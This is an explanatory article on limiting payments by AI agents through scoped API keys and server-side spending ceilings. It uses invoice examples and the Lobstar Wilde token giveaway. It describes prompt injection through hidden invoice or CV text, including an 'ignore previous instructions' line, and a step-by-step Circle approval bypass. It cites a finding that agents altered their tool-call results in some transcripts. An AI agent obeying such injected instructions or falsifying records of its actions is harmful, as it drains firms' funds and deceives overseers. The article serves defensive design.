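# Scoped API keys and server-side spending limits for AI agents that move money

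## How an AI agent comes to hold the power to pay

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Some of those actions now move money. Agents pay invoices, buy data and computing time, and send stablecoins, which are digital tokens whose issuers aim to keep them at the value of a currency such as the dollar. For any of this an agent needs a credential that a bank, a card issuer or a wallet company will accept. Often that credential is an API key, a secret string of characters that a program attaches to its requests much as a person types a password. (API stands for application programming interface, the set of requests that a company's computers accept from other programs.)

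A firm that gives an agent an API key for making payments will usually want to limit their amount, payee, category or time. It can write the limit into the model's instructions. It can also set the limit at the payment provider, whose server then refuses any request that breaks it. Much of the disagreement about agents and money is over which of these methods to trust, and it is hard to follow without knowing what happens between a model's output and the movement of money.

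Payment systems built for AI agents are new. Davies (2026), in *API Gateway for Agentic Payments*, dates Mastercard's Agent Pay to April 2025, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol to October 2025 and Stripe's Machine Payments Protocol to March 2026. According to Philips (2026), an engineer at the American bank Lead Bank, most teams still improvise by giving the agent a corporate card or storing an API key somewhere in its workflow.

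### The invoice example

An example with an invented firm and figures makes the later arguments easier to check. Each working day, an agent pays twelve of the firm's supplier invoices, which average $75 and never exceed $180. The account holds $60,000. The agent's key has a per-transfer ceiling of $200, which is the most the agent can send in one payment, and per-period ceilings of $1,000 a day and $20,000 a month. An ordinary day's payments total $900, which is $100 below the daily ceiling. Over 22 working days, they total $19,800, which is $200 below the monthly ceiling.

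Such a firm may not need an agent, since an ordinary script could pay a fixed list of suppliers on fixed dates. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies advise organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, as some alternatives may carry less risk. The firm presumably uses a model because it can read invoices that arrive as scans, emails and attachments in different layouts. The problem is that the same program then reads text from outside the firm and makes payments.

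### From the model's output to the bank

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text, so it cannot pay anyone on its own. The invoice agent's prompt contains the firm's instructions, the contents of the invoice and the results of any earlier steps. The rest of the agent is software that gives the model tools, and so a range of actions to choose from. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this software "scaffolding" in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026).

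Tool calls connect the model to the payment system. A developer describes each tool to the model by name, purpose and inputs. A tool that creates a transfer, for example, might need an account number and an amount. When the model's output contains a request in that form, the surrounding application reads it, runs the matching code and sends the result back to the model as text. This repeats until the model's output contains no further call or the run stops for another reason. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own", although for a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the code instead of the customer's application. OpenAI's *Function calling* also describes the developer's code as taking the action.

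Suppose a paper merchant's invoice for $75 comes due. The model outputs a tool call containing the merchant's account number and the figure 75. This is only text, and the firm's application could still discard it. To make the payment, the application turns the text into a request, attaches the API key, and sends it to the server of the payment provider, the company that holds the firm's account. The model doesn't need to receive the key, since it gets only the tool's description and the result. But an agent that can also run shell commands on the same machine may be able to read the key from a file.

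At the provider, the key identifies the account and determines which actions the server will allow. An unrestricted key gives its holder broad power. A Stripe notice of August 2026 says that someone holding a customer's key may be able to issue refunds, create payouts and change the destination of payouts on connected accounts, among other things. Stripe therefore recommends restricted keys, which work only for chosen actions. If the firm has set limits, the payment check also belongs at the provider. This code compares the request with the limits and accepts or refuses it.

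What happens after acceptance depends on the provider. Increase's *Sending an ACH Transfer* describes the steps at one American company that offers accounts through an API, for transfers over ACH, the main US network for low-value bank transfers. Increase first puts a hold on the $75 so that the firm cannot spend it twice. It then submits the transfer in a file to the Federal Reserve, which usually acknowledges the file within fifteen minutes and passes the details on to the merchant's bank. The money moves later, at fixed times of day, between the two banks' accounts at the Federal Reserve. The firm cannot cancel the transfer once Increase has submitted it.

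Nobody confirms that the right person received the money, either. The receiving bank sends no notice when it credits its customer, so an ACH payment is assumed to have succeeded unless the bank returns it. Increase's *Transactions and Transfers* gives the example of a $100 vendor payment with a wrong account number, which the receiving bank returns the next day. But the reason for a return is typically an unrecognised account number, a closed account or a lack of funds. None of these applies if the number belongs to an open account controlled by a fraudster.

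### Authorisation, settlement and the three routes

The $75 payment was approved first, and the money moved later. The approval is called authorisation, which the European Central Bank's *Glossary of terms related to payment, clearing and settlement systems* defines as the consent a participant gives in order to transfer funds. The movement of the money is called settlement. The two can happen at different times and, on some routes, for different amounts. This matters for limits because a payment check normally acts at authorisation.

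Cards most clearly show the gap between approving a payment and moving the money. Under Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a firm can give each agent its own virtual card, which is a card number without a physical card. When the agent uses the number at a shop's checkout, Stripe sends the firm's server the merchant and the amount. The server has two seconds by default to approve or decline. If it doesn't respond in time, the outcome depends on the card's preset rules. Approval only places a hold on the money, and settlement usually follows within one or two days.

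The amount settled may differ from the amount authorised because a restaurant adds a tip, for example, or a supplier makes a mistake. In Stripe's example, a $75 authorisation settles at $92, and the customer can then dispute the extra $17. Increase's *Card payment lifecycle* describes cases where settlement follows the authorisation less closely. A merchant can settle one authorisation in several pieces as goods ship. A petrol pump places a $175 hold before anyone knows how much fuel the driver will take. A merchant can also settle a charge that no one authorised, called a force push, which the issuer may contest afterwards under the card network's rules.

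In **bank transfers** of the kind that paid the paper merchant, by contrast, the firm sends a stated amount to a stated account, and that amount settles. (ACH also has debits, in which the payee pulls money from the payer's account with the payer's authorisation.) A transfer can still be returned days later, but Increase records the return as a second transaction and leaves the first unchanged. Customers can also have transfers wait for a colleague's approval, with the money on hold in the meantime.

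**Stablecoin payments** can dispense with the seller's account system altogether. The best-known method for agents is x402, an open standard from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that takes its name from a web status code, 402, "Payment Required". That code had sat almost unused since 1997. The sequence in Coinbase's *How x402 works* runs roughly like this:

1. The agent requests something from a seller's server, for instance a set of company records.
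2. The server answers with a price, an address to pay and the forms of payment it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the agent sends the request again with the signature attached.
4. The seller has a facilitator, a separate payment service, verify the signature.
5. The seller does the work, has the facilitator settle the payment, and returns the records.

An x402 payment takes seconds and needs no human approval, according to Base's *x402 payments*, and any agent with a funded wallet can make one without a prior relationship with the seller. In the version that Fireblocks' *x402 concepts* describes, each signature covers a single transfer of a specific amount, so the seller cannot use it to take more later. Coinbase also lets sellers have the buyer authorise a maximum and then charge only for what the buyer used, so the amount charged can be less than the amount authorised.

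The payments are tiny so far. Spark's *x402*, a vendor page, cites Coinbase's count of 165 million transactions by April 2026, worth roughly $50 million in total. The average payment is therefore about thirty cents, far less than a $75 invoice.

Limiting spending on the provider's server is more complicated here because, as Cloudflare's *x402* points out, the buyer needs no API key with the seller. Instead, the wallet authorises the payment by signing it with a private key. If that key sits inside the agent's own process, the model's output can lead to a valid payment without any provider checking it. Philips wants the wallet to keep signing keys out of the agent process and to apply the spending rules before money moves. When a wallet company does this on its own server, the agent, like the invoice agent, sends a request with a credential to a server it does not control, which accepts or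 refuses the request.

### Error, manipulation and theft

Unwanted payments have three causes, which are easy to confuse because the payments look much the same on a bank statement.

The agent may make a mistake, such as misreading $75.00 as $7,500 or paying an invoice twice because the reply to its first request never arrived. Philips mentions retry loops, in which an agent keeps repeating a failing step, as a source of spending that looks like fraud, and Davies warns that a buggy agent can use up a budget in minutes. DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* describes a better-known case, in which a trading agent sent a stranger some 52 million tokens after a request for about $300. Its developer blamed the error on a session reset. NIST separates this risk from attacks and includes under the same heading models that satisfy the letter of a goal in ways their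 users did not intend.

A third party may also manipulate the agent, typically through prompt injection, in which an outsider's text changes what the agent does even though the agent reads it as data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. An attacker could do the same with an invoice, using white text on a white page to say that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent must pay the new account at once. NIST calls the attack "agent hijacking" when it leads an agent to take harmful actions.

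David C traces the weakness to the way language models work. Software that queries a database can keep commands and data separate. A language model receives one stretch of text and predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, and nothing in that process marks the firm's sentences as instructions and the supplier's as data. Developers can train a model to favour the firm's instructions, which makes attacks harder, but he doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the attacks. Some manipulation doesn't depend on this weakness. A convincing invoice for goods that never arrived contains no hidden instruction, yet it can fool both agents and human clerks.

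A thief who steals a key can bypass the agent and send requests to the provider from another computer. Keys can leak through routine handling, and Philips describes them being copied into scripts and reused across systems that weren't designed to hold them. The customer generally bears the loss. Under Stripe's agreements, for example, the account holder is responsible for losses from a compromised key. The causes can also combine, as when an injected instruction leads an agent to reveal its key to the attacker.

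Training the model better might prevent a misread figure or a successful injection, but it does not stop a thief who already has the key. The provider's server may be unable to distinguish these cases, because in each one it receives a valid key, a payee and an amount.

### Four views of where to put the restraint

Some argue that limits belong outside the model, in ordinary code such as the provider's payment check, because that code gives the same answer whatever text the model has read. Others rely on the model to decline payments its user would not want, which developers try to encourage through training and instructions. A third group would tie each payment to a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user authorised the agent to buy or pay. Davies lists Google's Agent Payments Protocol among the systems that use signed credentials in this way. A fourth group thinks a person should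 approve payments, or at least the consequential ones, before they go out.

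## The case for enforcing limits outside the model

In February 2026, the trading agent Lobstar Wilde sent 52 million tokens to a man who had asked it on the social network X for 4 SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, then worth about $320. The tokens bore the agent's name and were its whole holding. The agent's developer, Nik Pash, valued them at roughly $450,000 in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. He first suspected prompt injection but concluded that nobody had attacked the agent.

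Pash had given the agent a wallet with $50,000 in it. Strangers created the token and gave the agent 5% of the supply, and it began routinely buying a few hundred dollars' worth for people who begged in its replies. Then its session crashed because a tool call's name exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. Pash had to start a new session, which wiped the conversation but not the agent's files, and none of those files mentioned the 5% stake. The agent recovered the routine from old transcripts, but not the state of its wallet. It bought about $300 of tokens for the man on X and checked its balance only afterwards. It assumed that all 52 million tokens there came from the purchase, and sent them all.

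A spending limit in the prompt can fail even when the model follows it, because the model also supplies the figures. An instruction not to give away more than $500 might not have helped here. The model could have followed it and still sent everything, because it had estimated that the tokens cost about $300. A payment check on a server would have multiplied the number of tokens in the request by a market price, so the gap in the agent's memory would not have affected the result.

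With a per-transfer ceiling of $500, the server would have refused the transfer, and the agent could have lost at most $500 in that request, or about 0.1% of the $450,000. The $300 gift would have gone through, and so would the $500 that the agent paid each of several people later that day for running errands. But a program stuck in a loop could still have emptied the holding with 900 transfers of $500. To limit the total, Pash would also have needed a per-period ceiling, such as $1,000 a day, which would have made the holding last at least 450 days.

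The transfer's dollar value is uncertain. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives $441,000, while the agent's own post, which ForkLog reproduces, gave a quarter of a million. Both are hundreds of times the ceiling, so the server would have refused the transfer either way. The token's price matters more for transfers near the limit. If 52 million tokens are worth $450,000, a $500 ceiling allows about 58,000 tokens, but if they are worth $250,000, it allows 104,000. A firm that pays in a thinly traded token may do better to set the ceiling in tokens.

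Pash mentions no limit on the wallet. The precautions he lists are habits for engineers, such as knowing what survives a reset and checking a balance before and after a transaction, and he admits he knew them and still made the mistake. The error drew so much trading in the token that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day, but a firm that overpays a supplier is unlikely to have similar luck.

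AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a payment service for agents called AgentCore payments, and its reasons for putting spending limits outside the model fit the Lobstar case well. According to AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, an agent may make many decisions in a long session with no person present. A language model's output also varies, so a developer cannot guarantee that the model will never pay twice after a retry or mistake a response for permission to spend. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* adds that controls differ when each team writes them into its own application, whereas a shared layer applies the same controls to every agent.

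### Older ideas in computer security

Computer scientists faced the same problem long before language models. In 1972 James Anderson wrote the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted to run programs for many users, some of them possibly hostile, on one computer. He described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data against that program's permissions. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. It could then enforce limits even on programs that were large, buggy or malicious.

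Checking a payment against a spending limit takes a few lines of code, which people can read and test. Nobody can test a language model against every text an outsider might write. A reference monitor must be simple enough to test thoroughly, so a second language model that reviews payments would not count as one, though it may catch problems that a spending limit misses.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder turned such ideas into a list of design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under least privilege, a program has only the permissions its job requires. Stripe's restricted keys apply this principle to payments. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access, as Anderson had demanded. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to refuse access unless a rule permits it, which is how an allowlist of payees works.

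Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the closest precedent for a manipulated agent, a compiler on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system had no way to determine on whose behalf the compiler was writing.

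A fraudster who plants a new account number in an invoice is in the customer's position, because he has no access to the firm's money but the agent does. A ceiling on the provider's server reduces the authority that a confused agent can misuse, but it doesn't prevent the agent from being confused. A $75 payment to the fraudster would still pass a check on amounts alone.

### The bound and its proof

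For a per-period ceiling, one can prove how far that authority extends. Call the ceiling B and the running total S, which starts each window at zero. When a request arrives for an amount a, which must not be negative, the check does one of two things:

- If S + a ≤ B, it accepts the payment and raises S to S + a.
- Otherwise, it refuses the payment and leaves S as it was.

S can then never exceed B. At the start, S = 0 ≤ B. Suppose S ≤ B before some request. If the check refuses the request, S does not change. If the check accepts it, the new total is S + a, which the check requires to be at most B. Either way, S ≤ B afterwards, so by induction the same holds after any number of requests.

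In the invoice example, the agent has paid its twelve invoices by the afternoon, and the day's total, S, is $900. A forged invoice then leads it to request $7,500. The server refuses because the request exceeds both the $200 per-transfer ceiling and the $100 left under the daily limit. It also refuses a request for $150, which would bring the total to $1,050. A request for $100 succeeds and brings S to the $1,000 limit, so the server refuses all further transfers until the next day.

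The proof holds whether the model read the invoice correctly, misread it or followed an attacker's text, even if the attacker knows S and B to the cent. AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) describes its spending limits as enforced "deterministically", which here means that the same request against the same total always gets the same answer. A low rate of successful manipulation of the model does not cap the loss, because an attacker can try again and one success may empty the account.

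S is only a number in the provider's database, however, and the firm cares about its money. The money is safe to the same extent only under three conditions:

1. Every payment passes the check.
2. The running total is right.
3. The agent cannot change the ceiling.

If the firm has also given the agent a company card, a ceiling on transfers doesn't limit card purchases, and the true total is S plus card spending. If the server records a $75 authorisation that later settles at $92, S is $17 too low. S also goes wrong when two requests arrive together and the server checks both against the old total before adding either. If the agent can raise the limit B, the theorem still holds, but for whatever B the agent chooses.

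A per-transfer ceiling is simpler to enforce because the server only has to compare each amount with M. It needs no record of earlier payments, so an error in the running total cannot affect it. The other two conditions are Anderson's requirements that the mechanism run every time and that nobody tamper with it. The condition about the total is needed because a budget, unlike permission to read a file, runs out with use.

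An agent might escape a spending limit in AgentCore payments without changing it. The budget belongs to a session, which also has an expiry time. AWS's *Create a payment session* gives the example of $100 and 60 minutes, but the budget is optional, so a session may have no spending limit. A program that can both open sessions and pay from them could open another with a larger budget. AWS's *IAM roles for AgentCore payments* therefore advises customers not to give one role both permissions, and the role that opens sessions is explicitly denied permission to make payments. But customers assign these roles themselves, so a customer who combines the permissions for convenience loses the protection.

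A known maximum loss also makes it easier to give an agent more to do. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) argues that the economic value of such systems comes from widening the set of actions that people can safely delegate, an aim it calls "bounded autonomy". The firm with the invoice agent has to decide whether it could stand to lose $1,000 in a day, rather than whether it trusts the model with $60,000. AWS advises customers to start with a small budget and raise it as the agent proves reliable.

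### Where a limit can sit

The same rule, "no payment above $200", can appear in five places, which differ mainly in who could change the rule and how a payment could get around it.

| Place | Who could alter the limit | How a payment could skip it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Whoever writes the instructions and, in effect, anyone whose text the model reads | The model forgets the limit, misapplies it or gives way to an injection |
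| The agent's own code | Anyone who can edit the program or its settings, possibly including the agent | Other code on the same machine pays without calling the check |
| A proxy between agent and provider | Whoever administers the proxy | The agent obtains a credential that the provider accepts directly |
| The provider's server | The provider and the customer's administrators | The agent pays from a different account, card or wallet |
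| A blockchain contract | Whoever holds the contract's administrative keys, if it has any | The agent pays with money held outside the contract |

A prompt is easy to add and can express rules that no payment check could apply, such as "pay only for goods that we ordered and received". But it is weak as the only limit, because the program that has to follow the rule also determines whether it has been met.

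A check in **the agent's own code** improves on this, since ordinary code makes the comparison. *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) describes a Python wrapper around the standard software library through which an agent makes x402 payments. When a seller's server quotes a price, the wrapper checks it against limits per payment, for any 24 hours and for each seller's host before the wallet signs anything. If the price breaks a limit, the wrapper blocks the payment. This can stop a hostile server from collecting an inflated price or an endless series of small charges.

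The wrapper's weakness is that it runs in the same process as the agent. Stantchev built it as a drop-in replacement for the standard library, and an agent that can edit and run code could presumably put the standard library back. Such an agent could also change the limits, or find the signing key and construct a payment itself. Stantchev leaves insider threats to the signing key out of scope. The main experiments test how well the wrapper finds personal data in payment records, so they don't show how well its spending limits resist attack. The wrapper may be enough for an agent that can only call a few fixed tools.

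There is some evidence that agents interfere with records they can access. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, into an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators reviewed. Attacking a platform is very different from paying invoices, but an agent could similarly alter a running total of its spending if that total were kept in a file it can write to.

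**A proxy** is a separate program that stands between the agent and the provider and holds the credential. AWS's AgentCore payments works roughly this way. The money stays in a wallet at Coinbase or at Privy, Stripe's wallet service, and never passes through AWS. AWS keeps the developer's keys for the wallet company in an encrypted vault, away from the agent's code. When the agent asks to pay, the service checks the amount against the session's budget before the wallet signs. If signing fails, the service restores the amount it deducted. AWS opened the service for general use in August 2026 (*AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026).

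An agent could bypass the budget by finding another way to access the wallet. For example, a developer might have tested the system with a Coinbase key and left the key in the settings of the machine where the agent runs. A payment made with that key would not pass through AWS, so it would not count against the session's budget.

A stray key matters less when the provider's server checks the limits, because a request made with that key still reaches the same server. Fireblocks, which keeps digital assets for businesses, enforces every limit on its server and writes of its x402 software, "The agent enforces no spending limit of its own." The agent can check that the vault, the account it pays from, holds enough money, but a developer can turn that check off. If the vault has enough money, it pays whatever the merchant quotes unless one of the customer's rules at Fireblocks forbids it. The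 agent never holds the private key, so it asks Fireblocks to sign the payment. Fireblocks first applies the customer's rules, which can include a cap per transaction, an hourly or daily ceiling, and an allowlist. According to Fireblocks, these rules hold even if an attacker takes over the machine that runs the agent, an attack that would expose Stantchev's wrapper.

Fireblocks also treats the vault's balance as a hard ceiling, and advises customers to keep it small and refill it on a schedule. An agent cannot send tokens it doesn't have, so the balance limits losses even when the rules contain mistakes. But it limits them to the intended amount only if the firm controls what comes in or moves unexpected deposits out. In the Lobstar case, Pash put $50,000 into the wallet, and the agent gave away nine times as much because strangers had added tokens of their own.

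Fireblocks still recommends some additional checks in the agent, such as a list of approved merchant websites. This seems sensible, because the agent's software can identify which website requested the payment, while a signing server may receive little more than an address and an amount. The customer also has to trust the provider's code and staff. AWS and Fireblocks both sell the controls they recommend, and neither AWS's post nor Fireblocks' guide reports a test in which someone tried to break them.

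A smart contract can reduce that dependence on the provider. It is a program run by all the computers in a blockchain network, and it can hold tokens and release them only under its own rules. If a firm keeps its tokens in a contract that pays out at most $1,000 a day, the network will reject a larger payment even if the wallet company signs it. However, the contract's creator may have kept an administrative key that can replace the rules. If nobody has such a key, nobody can raise the limit or fix a bug.

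Some contracts with a payment limit compensate users for violations instead of blocking payments. In the design by Hua and colleagues, the company that runs an agent registers a promise, such as keeping each payment within a cap, and deposits money to back it. The contract stores a fingerprint of the promise so the company cannot rewrite it later. The agent can still overpay, and a user who notices must file a claim and post a bond. The company then has three days to produce its records. If an independent verifier finds that the agent broke the promise, the contract pays the user a preset sum.

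Hua and colleagues tested this design on three sets of tasks, with several kinds of promises. Their system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% after they changed the agents' software to record approvals and other details in a more structured form. They argue, reasonably, that nobody will prevent every failure, and compensation is useful for harm that no simple rule can stop in advance. But a cap on payments is a simple rule, and refusing a $7,500 transfer is easier than disputing it afterwards. Claims under their design also depend on the assumption that the agent cannot bypass the recording of its actions, much as a cap depends on every payment passing the check.

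## What a payment key can be restricted to

A $200 limit allows both a $75 payment to the paper merchant and a $75 payment to a fraudster. To accept one and refuse the other, the provider's server has to check something besides the amount. Many providers do this with scoped keys, which are API keys that the server accepts only for listed actions, payees, assets or times.

### How the server applies a scope

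A scoped key is often just a random string, and the permissions sit in a database that the agent cannot edit. Tari, a cryptocurrency project, documents this arrangement for its wallet program, which acts as the server in this case. In Tari's *API Keys for AI Agents*, a key works as follows:

1. An administrator names the key and lists its permissions, such as reading the balance of one account or sending money from it.
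2. The program generates 32 random bytes, turns them into text and shows the result once. It stores the permissions next to a hash of the key, a fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the key.
3. The agent attaches the key to every request.
4. The program finds the stored row that matches the key and compares the permissions in that row with those the request needs.

The program takes a key's permissions only from the stored row, so an agent gains nothing by claiming to be an administrator. An injected instruction can change what the agent asks for, but it can't change the row unless the key has administrative permission. Once an administrator revokes a key in the same table, the next request with it fails, although a request whose key the program has already looked up still goes through.

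One of Tari's code examples connects to a wallet program on the same computer as the agent. A developer who copies that set-up should check that the agent cannot write to the program's files, since an agent that can edit the permissions table could give itself any permission.

### Actions

The simplest scope restricts the kind of request. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* describes how an account holder can set a key's permission to None, Read or Write for each type of record, such as charges, customers or disputes. Every permission starts at None, so an agent's request fails if the account holder forgot to grant a permission it needs. Someone who steals a key with only Read permission for disputes can look at disputes but cannot charge a card or trigger a payout.

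Stripe suggests running a program in a test environment to find out which permissions it needs, then removing the ones it never used. This suits ordinary software better than agents, which may reach the same result in a different way on the next run. If a firm removes too many permissions, Stripe will refuse some requests and name the missing permission in the error message. Excess permissions are harder to notice because they don't cause requests to fail.

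These permissions are coarse. Write permission covers deleting records as well as creating them, and permission to create refunds doesn't limit their size. Cryptocurrency exchanges separate trading from withdrawing, which is more useful for limiting theft. Kraken has separate permissions for reading balances, reading orders, and creating or cancelling orders. *Agent Access*, published by the trading service XATA, lists several venues where an agent's credentials can trade but not withdraw money. Anchorage Digital, which holds digital assets for institutions, advises customers to use separate keys for internal and external transfers.

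A thief with a trading-only key cannot send the money directly to himself. But he might use the key to make the account buy a thinly traded token from him at ten times its market price, which would have much the same effect.

### Payees and merchant categories

An allowlist of payees blocks payment of a forged invoice, because the fraudster's account number isn't on it. It does not help when a listed supplier charges for goods it never sent, or when a thief has taken over the supplier's bank account.

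Card companies also let customers restrict which merchants an agent can pay. The bank-account provider Mercury launched cards for agents in August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026). A person creates each virtual card, and the company sets its budget, eligible merchants and spending categories. Mercury automatically declines purchases outside those rules, and the agent cannot raise its own limit. Mercury's chief executive said customers had already been giving its ordinary virtual cards to agents. A competitor, Ramp, issues similar cards through Visa.

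Category rules are useful when the firm doesn't know the merchant in advance. In Stripe's example, a travel agent's card works only at airlines and hotels. But category rules allow payments to any hotel, including an overpriced or fraudulent one. They also apply only to cards, since bank transfers have no merchant category.

A firm can narrow the rule when Stripe asks the firm's server to approve a purchase, because the request includes any labels the firm attached to the card. In Stripe's example, the label is "supplier_acme" and the merchant's name is "Acme Supplies", so the firm needs code to match the two. If the matching is too loose, the server could approve a purchase from a fraudster with a similar name.

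Cloudflare is planning wallets for AI agents (Fortune, 4 August 2026). The owner of a Cloudflare account would put stablecoins in an Account Wallet and create a Virtual Wallet for each agent, which the agent would use through an API key. According to Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, the owner could give each Virtual Wallet an allowance, an allowlist and a maximum transaction size.

Customers could not yet use any of this when Cloudflare (2026) updated its documentation on 19 August. They could only reserve a handle, a readable name for a future wallet. The handle could not send, receive or hold money. Cloudflare has moved faster on the selling side, where its system for charging agents entered a closed beta for American buyers and sellers on 30 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*.

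Cloudflare gives out handles first come, first served. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) quotes a business owner who found that someone else had taken his company's name and several variants of it. Cloudflare hasn't said whether its allowlists will use handles. If they do, a customer could add an impostor to the list by mistake, and the server would then allow payments to the impostor.

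InfoQ also objects that all three of Cloudflare's controls compare a payment with a fixed limit, and none can express a relationship between payments. A firm might want to stop its agent from paying two vendors for the same thing within an hour. Similarly, the invoice agent could pay the same invoice twice, and an allowlist would accept both payments because each goes to a listed supplier for a permitted amount.

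InfoQ applies the criticism to providers in general, which seems slightly too broad. With Stripe's cards, the firm's server could look up earlier purchases before it approves the next one. But the firm has to write that code itself, and the server has two seconds to answer by default.

### Assets, blockchains and contracts

A wallet can hold many kinds of token, and the provider can restrict which ones the agent may send. Helius, which makes tools for Solana developers, gives the example of a trading bot whose wallet is with the company Turnkey. The bot may only transfer tokens, may only trade SOL and the dollar stablecoin USDC, and may not exceed 1 SOL per transaction. The asset rule alone would have stopped Lobstar Wilde from giving away its 52 million tokens, because they were neither SOL nor USDC. The server could have enforced the rule without knowing the tokens' price. But an asset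 rule alone would not stop an agent from giving away all its USDC.

Restrictions may also depend on the blockchain. Circle, which issues USDC, lets customers set one transfer limit across the Ethereum-compatible blockchains it supports, but they must set allowlists separately on each. If a firm adds an allowlist on one blockchain and forgets another, the agent can still call any contract on the second. The transfer limit counts only USDC and Circle's euro stablecoin, EURC, so it will not restrict transfers of other tokens there.

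Circle offers two kinds of allowlist, and the difference between them creates a gap. A recipient allowlist names the addresses that may receive money, and a contract allowlist names the smart contracts that the agent may call. USDC is itself a contract on these blockchains, and its approval function lets another address, called the spender, collect up to a stated amount later. When a customer swaps tokens on an exchange, the customer approves the exchange's contract, which then collects the tokens.

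Suppose an agent makes such swaps, so the firm puts the USDC contract and the exchange's contract on its contract allowlist. An attacker then injects an instruction to approve 90 USDC for his own address:

- Circle checks which contract the agent is calling. It is the USDC contract, which is on the list.
- Circle counts the approval at its full amount. If the agent has spent nothing else that month, 90 USDC is below the default limit of 100 USDC a month.
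- The contract allowlist does not check the spender, so Circle accepts the request.
- The attacker collects the 90 USDC in a transaction of his own, which does not go through Circle.

Circle's documentation describes this gap and how to close it. If the firm also sets a recipient allowlist, Circle checks the spender against it and refuses the attacker's address, but the firm has to know that it needs this extra rule. Circle describes the check only for approvals of USDC and EURC, so approvals of other tokens may still go to anyone.

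An agent that only makes plain transfers doesn't need approvals. Circle allows these transfers even when the USDC contract isn't on the contract allowlist, so the firm can leave that contract off the list to block approvals. Turnkey describes a finer restriction that limits an agent to specific functions on approved contracts, which might permit transfers and forbid approvals. An agent that makes swaps needs approvals, however, so its wallet would still have to check the spender.

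Developers should try this attack on their own wallets before relying on the rules. Circle's spending policies do not work on test networks, so testing them requires a wallet with real money.

### Expiry and number of uses

An expiry date limits how long a forgotten or stolen key remains useful. Tari's program treats an expired key as though it didn't exist. But a thief who steals a 30-day key on its second day can still use it for four weeks. A firm could create a new key for the invoice agent each morning and let it expire that evening. It would then need another program to create the keys, and that program's credential would be more dangerous than any key it made. Expiry also doesn't affect payments the provider has already submitted.

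Stripe offers cards that it cancels after one use. A second purchase with the same card fails, which protects against a merchant's website leaking the card number and against an agent stuck in a loop. It doesn't prevent the first purchase from being wrong. If the firm's suppliers took cards, the invoice agent would need twelve cards a day, or 264 in a month of 22 working days.

Stripe lets some customers have an agent create payment cards through the Model Context Protocol, a standard connection for AI tools. An agent with that permission could replace each used card with a new one, so a limit of one use per card would no longer limit the number of purchases.

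### A record for the invoice agent

The firm in the invoice example could combine these restrictions in the following record at its provider:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Key | A hash of the key, labelled "invoice agent" |
| Account | The firm's $60,000 account |
| Actions | Read transfers and create bank transfers |
| Payees | The bank account numbers of approved suppliers |
| Merchant category | Not used |
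| Asset | US dollars |
| Expiry | 30 days after creation |
| Number of uses | No limit |
| Ceilings | $200 per transfer, $1,000 a day, $20,000 a month |

By the afternoon the agent has paid eleven invoices, for a total of $825, and it makes three more requests.

Suppose an agent asks to pay a paper merchant $75. The server accepts the payment because the key is valid, the key's record allows bank transfers, and the merchant's account number is on the list of permitted payees. The payment would also bring the day's total to $900, which is within the daily limit.

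The agent receives a forged invoice with the paper merchant's name but a different account number, and requests another $75 payment. This would bring the day's total to $975, which is within every spending limit. The server still refuses the payment because the account number is not on the list of approved payees.

Another invoice contains a hidden instruction for the agent to refund $60 to a customer's card. Refunds are not among the listed actions, so the server refuses the request whatever its amount or payee.

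If the paper merchant really does change banks, the payee rule will also make the server refuse the next payment to it until somebody updates the list. A fraudster who understands this may try to fool that person instead of the agent.

A single product may not offer all these fields. For example, the permissions Stripe describes for restricted keys cover only actions, while its merchant categories and spending limits apply to cards.

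### One key for each agent

Suppose the firm adds a second agent to refund customers. If both agents share a key, the key's record has to allow refunds as well as transfers, so the invoice agent could make the $60 refund that the server refused above. With separate keys, each agent has only the permissions for its own job, and the firm can revoke one key without stopping the other agent.

For this reason, Stripe recommends a separate restricted key for each service. *Agent Keys Need Risk Budgets* (Crosley, 2026) makes the same argument about agents. Its main example is Shuriken's Agent Kit, which lets agents read market data and trade on Shuriken's platform. According to the documentation Crosley read in May 2026, a key has six categories of permission and the server refuses any call outside them. A user can start from a read-only or a trading template and restrict the key to particular wallets.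 The user can also pause or revoke the key without ending their own session.

According to Shuriken's guidance, reproduced on skills.cat, managing keys is a separate administrative permission that outside software rarely needs. This matters because an agent that could create keys could presumably create one with more permissions than its own.

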